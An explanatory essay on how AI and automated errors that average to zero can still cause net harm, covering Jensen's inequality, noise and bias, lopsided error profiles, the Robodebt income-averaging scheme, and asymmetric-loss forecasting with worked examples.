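# How AI errors that average to zero can still cause net harm

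## Why errors can cancel while their harms do not

Many AI systems set or estimate a quantity, such as a dose, a credit limit, or the number of days a patient will stay in hospital. Their answers are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. When these errors average to zero over many cases, statisticians call them unbiased. Whether the harms to the people affected also balance depends on how harm varies with error, and in many uses they do not.

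### Error, spread and harm

Suppose an AI sets a quantity whose right value is 10, choosing 12 half the time and 8 the other half. The error is the value set minus the right value, so the errors are +2 and −2. The average error, which statisticians call the bias, is (2 − 2)/2 = 0, so the errors are unbiased. Bias in this sense does not imply prejudice. The spread is how far errors typically lie from their average. It can be measured by the variance, which is the mean of the squared distances from that average (here 4), or by the standard deviation, σ, which is the square root of the variance (here 2).

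Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'*, use a bathroom scale to illustrate the difference between bias and noise, their word for spread. A scale that reads too high on average is biased. A scale that shows different readings when the same person steps on it several times in a row is noisy. Cheap scales are likely to be both.

A distribution of errors is symmetric around zero when errors of any given size are equally common in both directions. Researchers often assume this of unbiased systems. *Prediction accuracy versus rescheduling flexibility in elective surgery management* (2025), for example, simulates forecasts of hospital stays by adding errors from a bell curve centred on zero to the true lengths of stay. But errors can average zero without being symmetric, as nine errors of +1 and one of −9 do.

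The harm curve, H, gives the harm done by each possible value of the quantity, so H(12) is the harm of setting it to 12. The expected harm is the average harm over all the errors, weighted by how often each occurs. If the AI sets the quantity to 12 half the time and 8 the other half, the expected harm is ½H(12) + ½H(8). The harms cancel if this equals H(10), the harm if the AI always chose the correct value, 10.

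### When the harms cancel too

Suppose a household pays 3 euros a unit for electricity, its bill is based on an estimate of the units used, and the correct number is 10. An estimate of 12 overcharges the household by 6 euros, and an estimate of 8 undercharges it by 6 euros. If e is the error, positive for an overestimate and negative for an underestimate, the harm is H(10 + e) = H(10) + 3e. When the average error is zero, the expected harm is therefore H(10), the same as with no error. This is true of all unbiased errors when the harm curve is a straight line. If the errors are also symmetric, it can be true of a bent curve too, as long as the harm of each overshoot equals the benefit of the matching undershoot.

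The harms of opposite errors can cancel only if one of the errors leaves the person better off than the correct value would. This can happen with transfers of money, since a household gains when its bill is too low. It doesn't happen with a dose of medicine, because the right dose is the one that does the patient least harm. If that dose is 10 units, then 8 and 12 both do more harm, and neither error brings a benefit to offset the harm of the other. When the right value is the one that is best for the person affected, the harms of unbiased errors can only add up.

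The harms also cancel only if the gains and losses fall to the same party. If a household is billed for 12 units in March and 8 in April, it gets its 6 euros back. If one household gets all the bills for 12 and its neighbour all the bills for 8, the supplier still collects the right total, but the first household has paid for part of the other's electricity. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give the example of an insurer that overprices one policy and underprices another by the same amount, which has made two mistakes even though its average error is zero. When 48 underwriters at a large insurer priced the same risks, the typical gap between two of them was 55% of their average premium, while executives had expected about 10%.

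The conditions fail in several ways. The harm curve may be convex (curving upward), so that the harm added at 12 exceeds the harm saved at 8. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta* (Savage, 2026) gives as the reason plans built on average inputs go wrong. The two mistakes may do unequal harm, as when two missing units of oxygen injure a patient and two spare units go to waste. Harm may jump beyond some danger level. If that level is 11, every setting of 12 crosses it, and no setting of 8 makes up for that. An action may be irreversible, so that a later error in the opposite direction repairs nothing. A loss may also cause ruin, which ends the sequence before any offsetting gain can arrive.

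### Checking that the errors are unbiased

Testing whether errors average zero requires cases with known right answers. It also requires measuring the average and the spread separately, because errors can be large even when their average is small. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared language models' grades on student essays with human grades. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, graded about 25,000 school essays on a six-point scale. When its instructions included the full rubric, its average error was −0.05 points, but its average error ignoring sign was 0.60 points. When the same model graded grammar in a separate set of essays by learners of English, its average error was −1.04 points, and 1.06 ignoring sign, so nearly all of its error came from grading too low.

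A small average error is hard to detect when individual errors vary widely. Kucia and colleagues calculated how many essays were needed for a 95% confidence interval for the average error to exclude zero. For grammar, five were enough. For the overall grade on the six-point scale, it took 515 essays in one part of the data and 1,460 in the other. As a rule of thumb, detecting an average error b among errors with standard deviation σ takes about (2σ/b)² cases. With b = 0.05 and σ around 0.85, a plausible value for these grades, that is roughly 1,150, the same order of magnitude as their figures. With the same σ, a trial on fifty essays would have a margin of about a quarter of a point either way, so failing to detect an average error would rule out only the larger ones.

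Part of the spread comes from the model itself, which may answer the same question differently each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into squared bias, the part that recurs, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. They squared the bias for each question before adding, so opposite biases on two questions could not cancel. In the 2025 models they tested, variance made up a growing share of the error as the models reasoned for longer. This kind of spread is easy to measure because it requires no right answers. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman recommends the same procedure for human staff, which is to give interchangeable employees the same case and see how far their answers differ. But repetition cannot reveal a bias, since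 a model may give the same wrong answer thirty times.

An average of zero over everyone can also hide opposite biases in two groups. If some of a company's recruiters favour men and others favour women, its hiring may look unbiased overall while many of its choices are bad. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in AI models that scored drawings of a clock, a bedside test for cognitive impairment, from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). On 597 drawings, spread almost evenly over the six scores, GPT-5 came within one point of the human score 92% of the time. Yet it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Those 117 errors sum to −3 points, an average close to zero, even though GPT-5 overrated most of the worst drawings and underrated most of the best.

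Zhang and colleagues warn that scoring a severely impaired patient too high can lead to a missed case, while scoring an intact patient too low mostly adds false alarms. But their own screening rule counts any score of 3 or below as impaired, so scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4 does not change whether the patient counts as impaired. One-point errors at the ends of the scale would do harm where someone acts on the score itself, for instance to decide which patients to see first.

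Ordinary least squares, a standard statistical method, also squeezes answers toward the middle. It fits a line to data by minimizing the mean squared error, and its errors average zero for any given set of inputs. But Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, show that among cases whose true value is y, the average error is (R² − 1)(y − μ), where μ is the average outcome and R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the inputs explain. With R² = 0.8, cases 10 points above the average come out 2 points too low on average, and cases 10 points below it come out 2 points too high. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, found this pattern in a model that estimated wealth from satellite images of Africa. It overestimated the wealth of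 poorer places and underestimated that of richer ones, so an agency that used these estimates to allocate aid could pass over some of the neediest villages. One remedy the paper proposes is to stretch the predictions back out, which removes the bias at the extremes but magnifies the random part of each error.

Because any imperfect least-squares prediction shrinks in this way, a systematic error among cases sorted by their true outcome is not in itself a sign of a fault. A systematic error among cases sorted by something known beforehand, such as region or age, is stronger evidence of one, since the operators could usually have corrected for it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced a standard called multicalibration, argues that checks on a few large groups, such as those defined by race or gender, are too coarse. A small sample cannot support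 checks on every conceivable subgroup, because guaranteeing accuracy for all of them would amount to demanding perfect predictions. An auditor who picks a group after seeing the outcomes may have picked people who were simply lucky, which is a reason to name the groups in advance.

### What a lopsided error profile may reveal

In yes-or-no decisions, the balance between two kinds of mistake plays the role of the average error. A lender, for example, can refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it or grant one to someone who will default. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, use the term "error profile" for the rates of the two mistakes compared across groups of people. They argue that random errors should produce a symmetric profile, so a lopsided one suggests that the decision-maker either chose to favour one mistake or never considered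 the matter. In their view, the decision-maker should have to justify a lopsided profile.

There are sometimes good reasons to treat one kind of error as worse than the other. In criminal law, at least in its rhetoric, it is better to free ten guilty people than to punish one innocent person, and denying food stamps to a family in need almost certainly harms society more than granting them to a family that could do without. Other asymmetries serve the decision-maker. A lender loses money on every default but bears little of the harm to the people it wrongly refuses, so it may refuse far too many. Cofone and Strandburg therefore treat asymmetry as a clue and a reason to demand more disclosure, but not as conclusive.

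A test can make far more of one kind of mistake than the other even if nobody chose to favour either. Suppose a test errs for 10% of people with a condition and 10% of people without it, and a clinic gives it to 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the condition. It will miss 5 cases and raise 95 false alarms, because 950 of the people tested don't have the condition. An auditor should compare the two error rates, which are equal here, before inferring a motive from the counts.

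A system can also cause harm when its errors are symmetric. Credit scores are noisier for some social groups, and Cofone and Strandburg argue that wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals both hurt such a group. People wrongly refused credit lose the chance to invest, people wrongly approved tend to fall into worse debt, and the defaults feed back into the data that lenders use to score later applicants. Overall error rates can also hide the direction of the errors. COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants, but its errors more often counted against Black defendants and in favour of white ones.

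### A lean in the AI and a lean in the consequences

An AI is biased if its average error differs from zero, overall or within some group, and records of its errors can show whether it is. This is easy to confuse with a second problem, in which the average error is zero but an overshoot does more harm than an undershoot prevents. Detecting that problem takes more than error records, because it depends on what a setting of 12 or 8 does to people.

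Mean squared error, the usual summary score, can be the same for two AIs that cause different amounts of harm. It equals bias squared plus noise squared, an equation Kahneman calls trivial but extremely important. If the correct setting is 10, an AI that always sets 12 (bias 2, noise 0) and an AI that sets 12 or 8 with equal chance (bias 0, noise 2) both score 4. But if harm jumps above 11, the first AI causes that harm every time and the second causes it half the time. Mean squared error doesn't reflect this difference because it in effect treats harm as the square of the error in either direction.

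Subtracting 2 from every answer corrects the AI that always sets 12 when the right setting is 10. It also turns the unbiased AI's settings of 12 and 8 into 10 and 6, which gives an average error of −2. If only settings above 11 are dangerous and a setting that is too low does little harm, the subtraction makes that AI safer, though an audit of average error alone would rate it as worse.

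## Calculating the extra harm when the harm curve bends

The extra harm from a convex harm curve depends on how sharply the curve bends and how widely the errors spread. The calculation uses Jensen's inequality. Otto Hölder proved it in 1889 for curves that have a second derivative, and Johan Jensen proved the general version in 1906.

### Jensen's inequality and its proof

Let X be the value an AI sets, μ the average of X over many cases, and E[...] the average of whatever stands in the brackets. For a convex harm curve H, Jensen's inequality is

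E[H(X)] ≥ H(μ).

The average harm is at least as large as the harm at the average value. The difference, E[H(X)] − H(μ), is the Jensen gap, the extra harm that comes from spread alone.

Suppose a speed controller keeps a car at 10 metres per second on average, but runs it at 12 half the time and at 8 the other half. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so let the harm be H(x) = x². The harm is 144 at 12 and 64 at 8, which averages 104, while a steady 10 would give 100. The Jensen gap is the difference between these, 4. It is positive because the overshoot adds 44 and the undershoot removes only 36.

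The proof uses the tangent to the harm curve at μ, the line that touches the curve there and has the same slope, s. Its height at any value x is H(μ) + s(x − μ). A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so H(x) ≥ H(μ) + s(x − μ) for every x. Averaging both sides over all the cases removes the slope term, because μ is the average of x and so x − μ averages zero. This leaves E[H(X)] ≥ H(μ).

In the example, the tangent to x² at 10 is 100 + 20(x − 10). Its value is 140 at a speed of 12 and 60 at a speed of 8, which average 100. The curve lies 4 above the line at both speeds. The Jensen gap is therefore the average height of the harm curve above its tangent. It is zero if the errors have no spread, or if the curve is straight across the whole range of the errors. A concave curve lies below its tangent, so the inequality reverses and spread reduces the average harm. At a corner, where a convex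 curve has no single tangent, the argument works with any line that touches the corner and never rises above the curve. The errors don't need to be symmetric or follow a bell curve.

### How large the gap is

Near μ, the height of a smooth curve above its tangent is about ½H″(μ)(x − μ)². Here H″ is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope itself changes, and it measures how sharply the curve bends. The average of (x − μ)² is the variance, σ². So

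Jensen gap ≈ ½ × H″(μ) × σ².

For x², the second derivative is 2 everywhere and the variance in the example is 4, so the formula gives a gap of ½ × 2 × 4 = 4. This is exact because x² bends equally at every point. If harm is x⁴ and the speeds are the same, the formula gives 2,400, while the true gap is 2,416.

The approximation is less accurate when the errors are lopsided. The earlier example of nine errors of +1 and one of −9 has a variance of 9. If the harm is x³ and the operating point is 10, the formula gives a gap of 270, but the true gap is 198 because the one large error lands where the curve bends less. Reversing all the signs makes the large error an overshoot and raises the true gap to 342. The gap always lies between ½σ² times the smallest second derivative in the range of the errors and ½σ² times the largest, so knowing only the limits of the curvature is enough to bound it.

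### A test with two readings

Few people who run an AI system have a formula for the harm it does, but many could estimate the harm at a handful of values, which is enough for a rough calculation. They can draw the harm curve from records or expert judgement and mark the operating point, which is the average value the system sets. To estimate the extra harm per case, they can average the harm one standard deviation above that point and one standard deviation below it, then subtract the harm at the point itself. A negative result means that the spread reduces the average harm. The answer is exact when every error is one standard deviation in size, with half in each direction. Otherwise, it agrees with the curvature formula to the same order of approximation.

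Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, built a similar test. They call something fragile if it tends to suffer from variability. In one of their examples, a government expects unemployment of 9% and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion, although unemployment typically moves by about a percentage point over the period. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%. These average 312.5 billion, so the single forecast understates the expected deficit by 112.5 billion. A forecaster can make this mistake even with the right average unemployment rate and the right model of the budget.

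Their version divides the average of the two readings by the central one, giving 1.56 here, and they treat a ratio well above or below 1 as a warning. A ratio suits harms with no natural unit. It cannot be calculated when the harm at the operating point is zero, as it may be for a correct dose of medicine, so the difference is the safer measure in that case.

The test can work even when the harm curve is wrong. Taleb and Douady compare it to an inaccurate ruler, which cannot give a child's height but can show that the child is growing. If every estimate of harm is 50 too high, the subtraction removes the error, but an error in the curve's shape does not cancel. They apply the same reasoning to banks, arguing that a bank that has calculated its losses for a 15% fall in the stock market should also calculate them for falls of 10% and 20%. If losses increase more between 15% and 20% than between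 10% and 15%, the bank probably has more risk at the extremes than the first calculation showed. Taleb and Douady claim that the method outperforms conventional stress tests and other standard risk measures, though they support this with argument and examples rather than data.

Two readings of the harm curve can miss large harms. If harm is zero up to 15 and 1,000 beyond it, the readings at 8, 10 and 12 are all zero, yet normally distributed errors around 10 with a standard deviation of 2 would cross 15 in about six cases out of a thousand. A threshold like this calls for calculating how often the system crosses it.

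Rare, extreme errors can make the test underestimate the extra harm, even on a smooth curve. Suppose harm doubles with every unit and equals 1 at the operating point of 10. With a standard deviation of 2, the harm is 4 at 12 and 0.25 at 8, so the test estimates the extra harm at about 1.1. Now suppose an AI is exactly right in 96% of cases, ten units too high in 2% and ten units too low in 2%. Its standard deviation is also 2, but the extra harm is about 20, nearly all of it from the 2% of cases where harm reaches 1,024. Before trusting the test, an operator should check the largest recorded errors as well as the standard deviation.

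The curve may also rest on evidence from a narrow range. If a clinic has only seen doses between 9 and 11, its estimates of harm at 8 and 12 are guesses. Taleb and Douady recommend repeating the test with larger and larger steps to see whether the answer holds. That helps when someone can calculate or simulate the harm further out, but it doesn't make up for missing evidence. They acknowledge that the test also can't detect a cause of variation that the model of harm leaves out.

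### Comparing the remedies

The extra harm is proportional to the square of the spread, so halving the spread divides the extra harm by four. Speeds of 11 and 9 give an average harm of 101, so the extra harm falls from 4 to 1. Halving the curvature instead only halves the extra harm, to 2, which an operator could also achieve by cutting the spread by 29%.

Correcting the average does not change the gap. A controller that averages 11, with speeds of 13 and 9, causes an average harm of 125, compared with 121 for a steady 11. Lowering its average to 10 is well worth doing because it reduces the average harm to 104, but the gap remains 4. When the errors are already unbiased, there is no average error to correct. If the curve bends more sharply in some places than others, moving the average to where it bends less would shrink the gap, but this introduces a deliberate bias. Asymmetric loss, a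 scoring rule that penalizes errors in one direction more heavily, is the usual way to choose the size of that bias.

Asking the model the same question several times and averaging the answers can reduce spread. Averaging four independent answers halves the part of the spread that changes from run to run. It doesn't reduce any error that all four answers share, so the operator has to know which part is larger.

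Flattening the harm curve usually requires changing the AI's surroundings instead of the AI. An airport that runs close to full capacity suffers long delays when traffic rises by 10% and gains little when it falls by 10%. Taleb and Douady treat this asymmetry as a sign that a system is over-optimized. Spare runway slots would flatten the curve, so the same forecasting errors would do less damage.

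### Robodebt

An automated system in Australia demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, partly because a benefit schedule had a convex bend. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, which critics nicknamed Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The account below of how the scheme worked follows the overview from a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), as reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

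Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight, so that someone with no work in a given fortnight gets help then. The tax office held employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole financial year. The system compared these figures with the incomes recipients had declared and prompted recipients to explain any difference online. If they did not reply, did not explain the difference, or agreed that the employer's figure was right, the system divided that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income in each one. Where this implied that the person had been overpaid, the department raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

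The method was simple arithmetic and involved no machine learning. In *The Robodebt Tragedy*, the statisticians Trewin, Fisher and Cressie (2023) loosely call the scheme AI-based but add that it used no neural networks. Anton van den Hengel, director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning, objected in a statement from the centre (2023) that the scheme used no AI, only human decisions applied at scale.

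Cressie explained the false debts with Jensen's inequality in the University of Wollongong paper *Robodebt not only broke the laws of the land*. A simplified benefit schedule shows how they arise. A person who earns up to $200 in a fortnight receives the full benefit of $500. Each dollar earned above $200 reduces the benefit by 50 cents, so it reaches zero at an income of $1,200. The table gives the benefit for four people over two fortnights, calculated first from each person's actual incomes and then from their average income over the two fortnights.

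| Income in each fortnight | Average income | Correct benefit | Benefit after averaging | Result of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 and $1,600 | $1,200 | $200 + $0 = $200 | $0 + $0 = $0 | false debt of $200 |
| $400 and $1,000 | $700 | $400 + $100 = $500 | $250 + $250 = $500 | no difference |
| $0 and $400 | $200 | $500 + $400 = $900 | $500 + $500 = $1,000 | credit of $100 |
| $0 and $2,000 | $1,000 | $500 + $0 = $500 | $100 + $100 = $200 | false debt of $300 |

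The schedule has two bends. At $1,200 the benefit stops falling and stays at zero, so the curve bends upward. A person whose income moves back and forth across that point is entitled to more than the benefit at their average income, so averaging makes it look as though they owe money when they don't. At $200 the benefit starts to fall, so the curve bends downward, and averaging makes it look as though the department paid too little. Between the bends the schedule is straight, and averaging doesn't change the total. The last person's income crosses both bends, and the one at $1,200 has the larger effect.

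By this reasoning the scheme should have produced credits as well as debts. Cressie invents a student whose earnings were low in one year and high in the next, and argues that he was owed a credit for the first year and wrongly billed for the second. Because Jensen's inequality predicts credits at the lower bend, it cannot explain why the scheme only ever demanded money, although Trewin and colleagues suggest that it does. Cressie's guess that some line of code made the system ignore credits fits better.

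If the system did ignore credits, it also harmed people whose incomes stayed on a straight part of the schedule. The second person in the table earned $400 and then $1,000. Averaging makes the first fortnight look overpaid by $150 and the second underpaid by $150. These errors cancel exactly because the schedule is straight between those incomes, but a system that counted only the overpayment would bill this person $150.

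Averaging did more harm to people who were on benefit for only part of the year. Deanna Amato, whose court case forced the government to concede that the scheme was unlawful, had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and claimed a student benefit in the second. The system spread her wages over the whole year. On the simplified schedule, someone who earned $1,800 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then nothing for 13 would be entitled to $6,500 in the second half of the year. Averaging puts their income at $900 every fortnight, which cuts that entitlement to $1,950 and creates a false debt of $4,550. The same averaging implies that they could have drawn $1,950 in the first half, but a person who made no claim then gets no credit for it.

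The scheme left out real variation in people's incomes. The system itself made no random errors, since it would return the same answer every time it was given the same figures. Its estimates were also unbiased in the sense used here, because the evenly spread amounts added up to the employer's total, and the overestimates for some fortnights exactly matched the underestimates for others. Jensen's inequality applies whether a value varies because of a machine's mistakes or a person's working hours, but the remedy differs. A more consistent algorithm would have raised the same false debts, and only income figures for each fortnight would have removed them.

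Those incomes varied a great deal. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed departmental data for the commission and reported the results in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, and no more than 10% of those on any of the payments he studied. Of the people whose incomes varied, more than 80% had fortnights that differed from their own average by over $200. The two-reading test would have exposed the problem before any letters went out. On the simplified schedule, a person who earns $1,000 one fortnight and $1,400 the next is entitled to $100 in the first and nothing in the second, an average of $50, but the system would have used the $1,200 average income and assessed the correct benefit as zero.

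The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years of Robodebt, where its staff had previously examined about 20,000 files a year. Before Robodebt, staff used the tax office's figures to decide which files to check, and an officer then contacted the recipient or the employer before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department had told people on its website to keep them for only six months. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

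Trewin and colleagues put the number of debts raised through averaging at about 567,000, and note that the government conceded about 470,000 of them in 2020. They call this an error rate of around 80%, though it is more precisely the share of these debts that the government withdrew. Calculating the chance that the system would raise a debt against someone who owed nothing would require knowing how many such people it reviewed. Some people who received refunds may also have owed something, since the government refunded debts that rested only partly on averaging. Even so, the share is far above the 1% that a minister had quoted, which counted clerical slips in data entry.

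The department had plenty of warning. Lawyers at its sister department advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year left out averaging and said no legislation was necessary. Trewin and colleagues report that the tax office repeatedly warned that the assumption of even income was wrong, and they found no sign that anyone tested how much the results depended on it. They would have tested this by simulating recipients who owed nothing, running the algorithm on their incomes, and counting the debts.

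In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income alone could not establish a debt, and two months later the government stopped relying on it. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It described families who received debt notices at Christmas and recalled press reports of a young man's suicide. One of its 57 recommendations was that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them.

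Whiteford (2021) argues in *Debt by design* that the unlawful calculation was part of the policy from the beginning, rather than an error in carrying out a sound policy. A check on the curve would have shown officials what averaging did to people with uneven incomes, but it would not have made them act on the result.

### When spread costs little or helps

Insurance can make a person's harm curve concave. Suppose a homeowner's policy covers any damage above the first $1,000. If the damage is $1,000, the owner pays all of it. If the damage is instead either nothing or $2,000, with equal chances, the average damage is the same but the owner pays only $500 on average. The insurer pays the other $500, so the average total loss hasn't changed. An operator who finds a concave curve should check whether it describes everyone's losses or only one party's.

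Spread can help when a system makes several attempts and keeps only the best. Suppose each attempt scores 12 or 8 with equal chance, for an average of 10. With two independent attempts, the better one scores 12 three times out of four, so it averages 11. If each attempt scored 14 or 6 instead, the better of two would average 12. A low score does no harm when the other attempt scores high, because the system discards it.

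*The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors behave in a search of this kind, using automated machine learning, in which software looks for the best way to build a predictive model from a table of data. In each of eight rounds, the search picked one of 96 possible designs, scored it, and kept the best so far. Many such systems now use a language model as a critic, which reads the scores and suggests what to try next. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

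The researchers started from a competent search strategy and corrupted a set share of its choices. In one condition, each corrupted choice was a random untried design. In two others the errors were systematic, and the corrupted choice was either the worst remaining design or the worst of those similar to the current best. Random errors lowered AUC by less than 0.005 on every dataset, even when they replaced every choice. The search also still worked despite a good deal of systematic error, but on the main datasets it did so only up to a limit, which fell between corruption rates of 60% and 90%.

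Two facts explain the difference. A bad design can't lower the best score already found, so it only wastes a round. A random choice is as useful as a round of search with no critic because it still has a chance of finding something better, whereas a systematically bad choice has almost none. The uncorrupted search needed only about one to three good rounds out of eight to come close to the best available score, so it could waste most of its rounds but not all of them.

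Part of the result for random errors follows from the set-up. On these datasets the competent strategy beat random search by no more than about 0.005 AUC, so replacing its choices with random ones could hardly have lowered AUC by more than that. On a harder problem, where good guidance helps a lot, random errors would do more harm. Du and colleagues note the same limit on their mathematical result, which covers only a critic whose choices were uninformative to begin with.

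The real critics did harm that random errors could not have done. With suggestions from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller version of the model that graded the school essays, the search ended below random search on seven of eight datasets. It typically lost about 0.03 AUC, but in the worst case it lost 0.245, finishing at 0.68 where random search reached 0.93. In that run the model found a strong design in the first round, praised it in every later round, and kept proposing worse ones. The harm was much smaller with most of the stronger models, and it largely disappeared for the same small model when the researchers allowed 20 rounds and 250 designs.

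Keeping the best attempt protects people only if the failed attempts never reach them. A rejected design uses one round of computing, but a patient receives every dose an AI sets, so the average over all the doses matters. The system must also identify the best attempt. If its scores are noisy, it will tend to keep attempts that scored well by luck, and more spread in the scores makes this worse.

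Where both conditions hold, the remedies reverse in value, so reducing the spread gains little and removing a consistent lean gains a lot. Du and colleagues tried a rule that made the next choice at random whenever the critic's last suggestion had failed to improve on the best score. Across six datasets, the search averaged 0.0054 AUC below random search with the critic alone and 0.0005 above it with the rule.

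## Choosing an estimate or a cut-off when one mistake costs more

When overshooting does more harm than undershooting, or the reverse, an AI can reduce the total harm by leaning towards the less harmful mistake, even though its average error will no longer be zero. How far it should lean depends on how harmful each mistake is and how uncertain the AI is. A system that sets a quantity leans by choosing an estimate above or below the average, and one that makes yes-or-no decisions leans by raising or lowering its cut-off, the estimated probability above which it acts.

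### A fixed price for each unit of error

Suppose an AI decides every night how many loaves a bakery will bake the next day. Demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Each loaf short costs the bakery 9 euros in lost profit and customers, and each loaf left over costs it 1 euro. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

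The best number comes from asking whether one more loaf is worth baking. Let q be the number already planned and F(q) the probability that demand is no higher than q. The extra loaf goes to waste with probability F(q), which costs 1 euro. Otherwise somebody buys it, which saves 9 euros. Baking it pays as long as 9 × (1 − F(q)) is greater than F(q), and the two are equal when F(q) = 0.9. If a unit of shortage costs a and a unit of surplus costs b, the general rule is

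F(q) = a / (a + b).

The 90% quantile of the forecast is the value that demand stays below 90% of the time. On a bell curve, it lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 112.8 loaves.

If the bakery bakes 100 loaves, its average error is zero. Averaged over all days, it is 4 loaves short and has 4 left over, so it loses 4 × 9 + 4 × 1 = 40 euros a day. If it bakes 112.8, the average shortage is about half a loaf and the average surplus about 13.3 loaves, for a loss of about 17.50 euros a day. An audit of forecasting accuracy would still rate 100 as the better forecast, because its mean squared error is 100, compared with 264 for 112.8. People make a similar mistake in laboratory experiments on the newsvendor problem, where they tend to order too close to the average demand.

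A developer can train a model to forecast the 90% quantile directly by using quantile loss, which here penalizes the model 9 points for each unit a forecast is too low and 1 point for each unit it is too high. Training on squared error instead produces a forecast of the mean, regardless of which mistake is worse. An operator can check the quantile forecast by counting the days when demand exceeds it. If that happens on far more than one day in ten, something is wrong with the forecast.

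The cost estimates don't have to be exact. If the bakery believes that a missing loaf costs 18 euros when it really costs 9, it will bake 116.2 loaves and lose about 18.40 euros a day. If it believes the cost is 4.50, it will bake 109.1 and lose about 19 euros. Being wrong by a factor of two therefore adds less than a tenth to the loss, while treating the two mistakes as equally costly more than doubles it.

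The best forecast depends on the uncertainty as well as the costs. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger showed that if forecast errors follow a bell curve of constant width, the best forecast under asymmetric loss is the mean plus a fixed amount. In *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) extended the result to cases where the uncertainty changes over time. The best forecast is still deliberately biased, but the right amount of bias changes with the uncertainty. The table applies their formulas to the bakery on three kinds of day, all with a mean demand of 100, and shows the expected loss in euros.

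| Standard deviation of demand | Bake 100 | Bake 112.8 every day | Bake the 90% quantile for that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 3.5 (102.6 loaves) |
| 10 | 39.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 (112.8 loaves) |
| 20 | 79.8 | 44.4 | 35.1 (125.6 loaves) |

Christoffersen and Diebold prove that when uncertainty is low enough, a fixed safety margin gives a larger expected loss than no margin. An AI that adds the same margin to every answer can therefore do worse than an unbiased one on easy cases, and it still adds too little on hard ones.

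### A price that rises with the error

The quantile rule assumes that the tenth missing loaf costs as much as the first. Often it doesn't, and one common formula for such cases is the LINEX loss, which the economist Hal Varian introduced in 1975 in a paper on valuing real estate. A tax assessor who values a house slightly too low loses a little revenue, while one who values it much too high may face an expensive appeal. If e is the estimate minus the true value, the loss is

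L(e) = b × (exp(ae) − ae − 1).

The constant b only sets the units. The constant a controls the asymmetry, and when it is positive the loss grows almost exponentially for overestimates and almost linearly for underestimates. With a = 0.2 and b = 1, the loss is 4.4 for an overestimate of 10 and 1.1 for an underestimate of the same size, a ratio of about 4. For errors of 20, the losses are 49.6 and 3.0, a ratio of about 16.

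The best estimate balances these costs over everything the true value might be. If the true value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the expected loss of an estimate x is

b × (exp(a(x − μ) + a²σ²/2) − a(x − μ) − 1).

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when the exponential equals 1 and its exponent therefore equals 0. Solving for x gives

x = μ − aσ²/2.

With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 10 and a = 0.2, the best estimate is 90. Its expected loss is 2, compared with 6.4 for the unbiased estimate of 100. The gap between the best estimate and the mean is proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the gap, whereas it only doubles the bakery's margin. When a is close to zero, the loss is nearly the same as squared error and the gap almost disappears.

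Other harm curves may have no simple formula for the best setting. An operator can still find it by simulation, drawing many possible true values from the forecast, calculating each candidate setting's average harm over those draws, and choosing the setting with the lowest average. The quantile rule works for a forecast of any shape, but the simple LINEX formula requires the forecast to be a bell curve.

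Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, argued that a forecaster who minimizes an asymmetric loss will produce biased forecasts on purpose. He concluded that it is a mistake to treat a systematic lean as a sign of a faulty forecaster, as auditors often do. He pointed to a survey in which almost all economic forecasters had underestimated inflation and most had overestimated growth. The errors alone could not show whether the forecasters were irrational, had lived through an unusual period, or were avoiding the mistake that would hurt them more.

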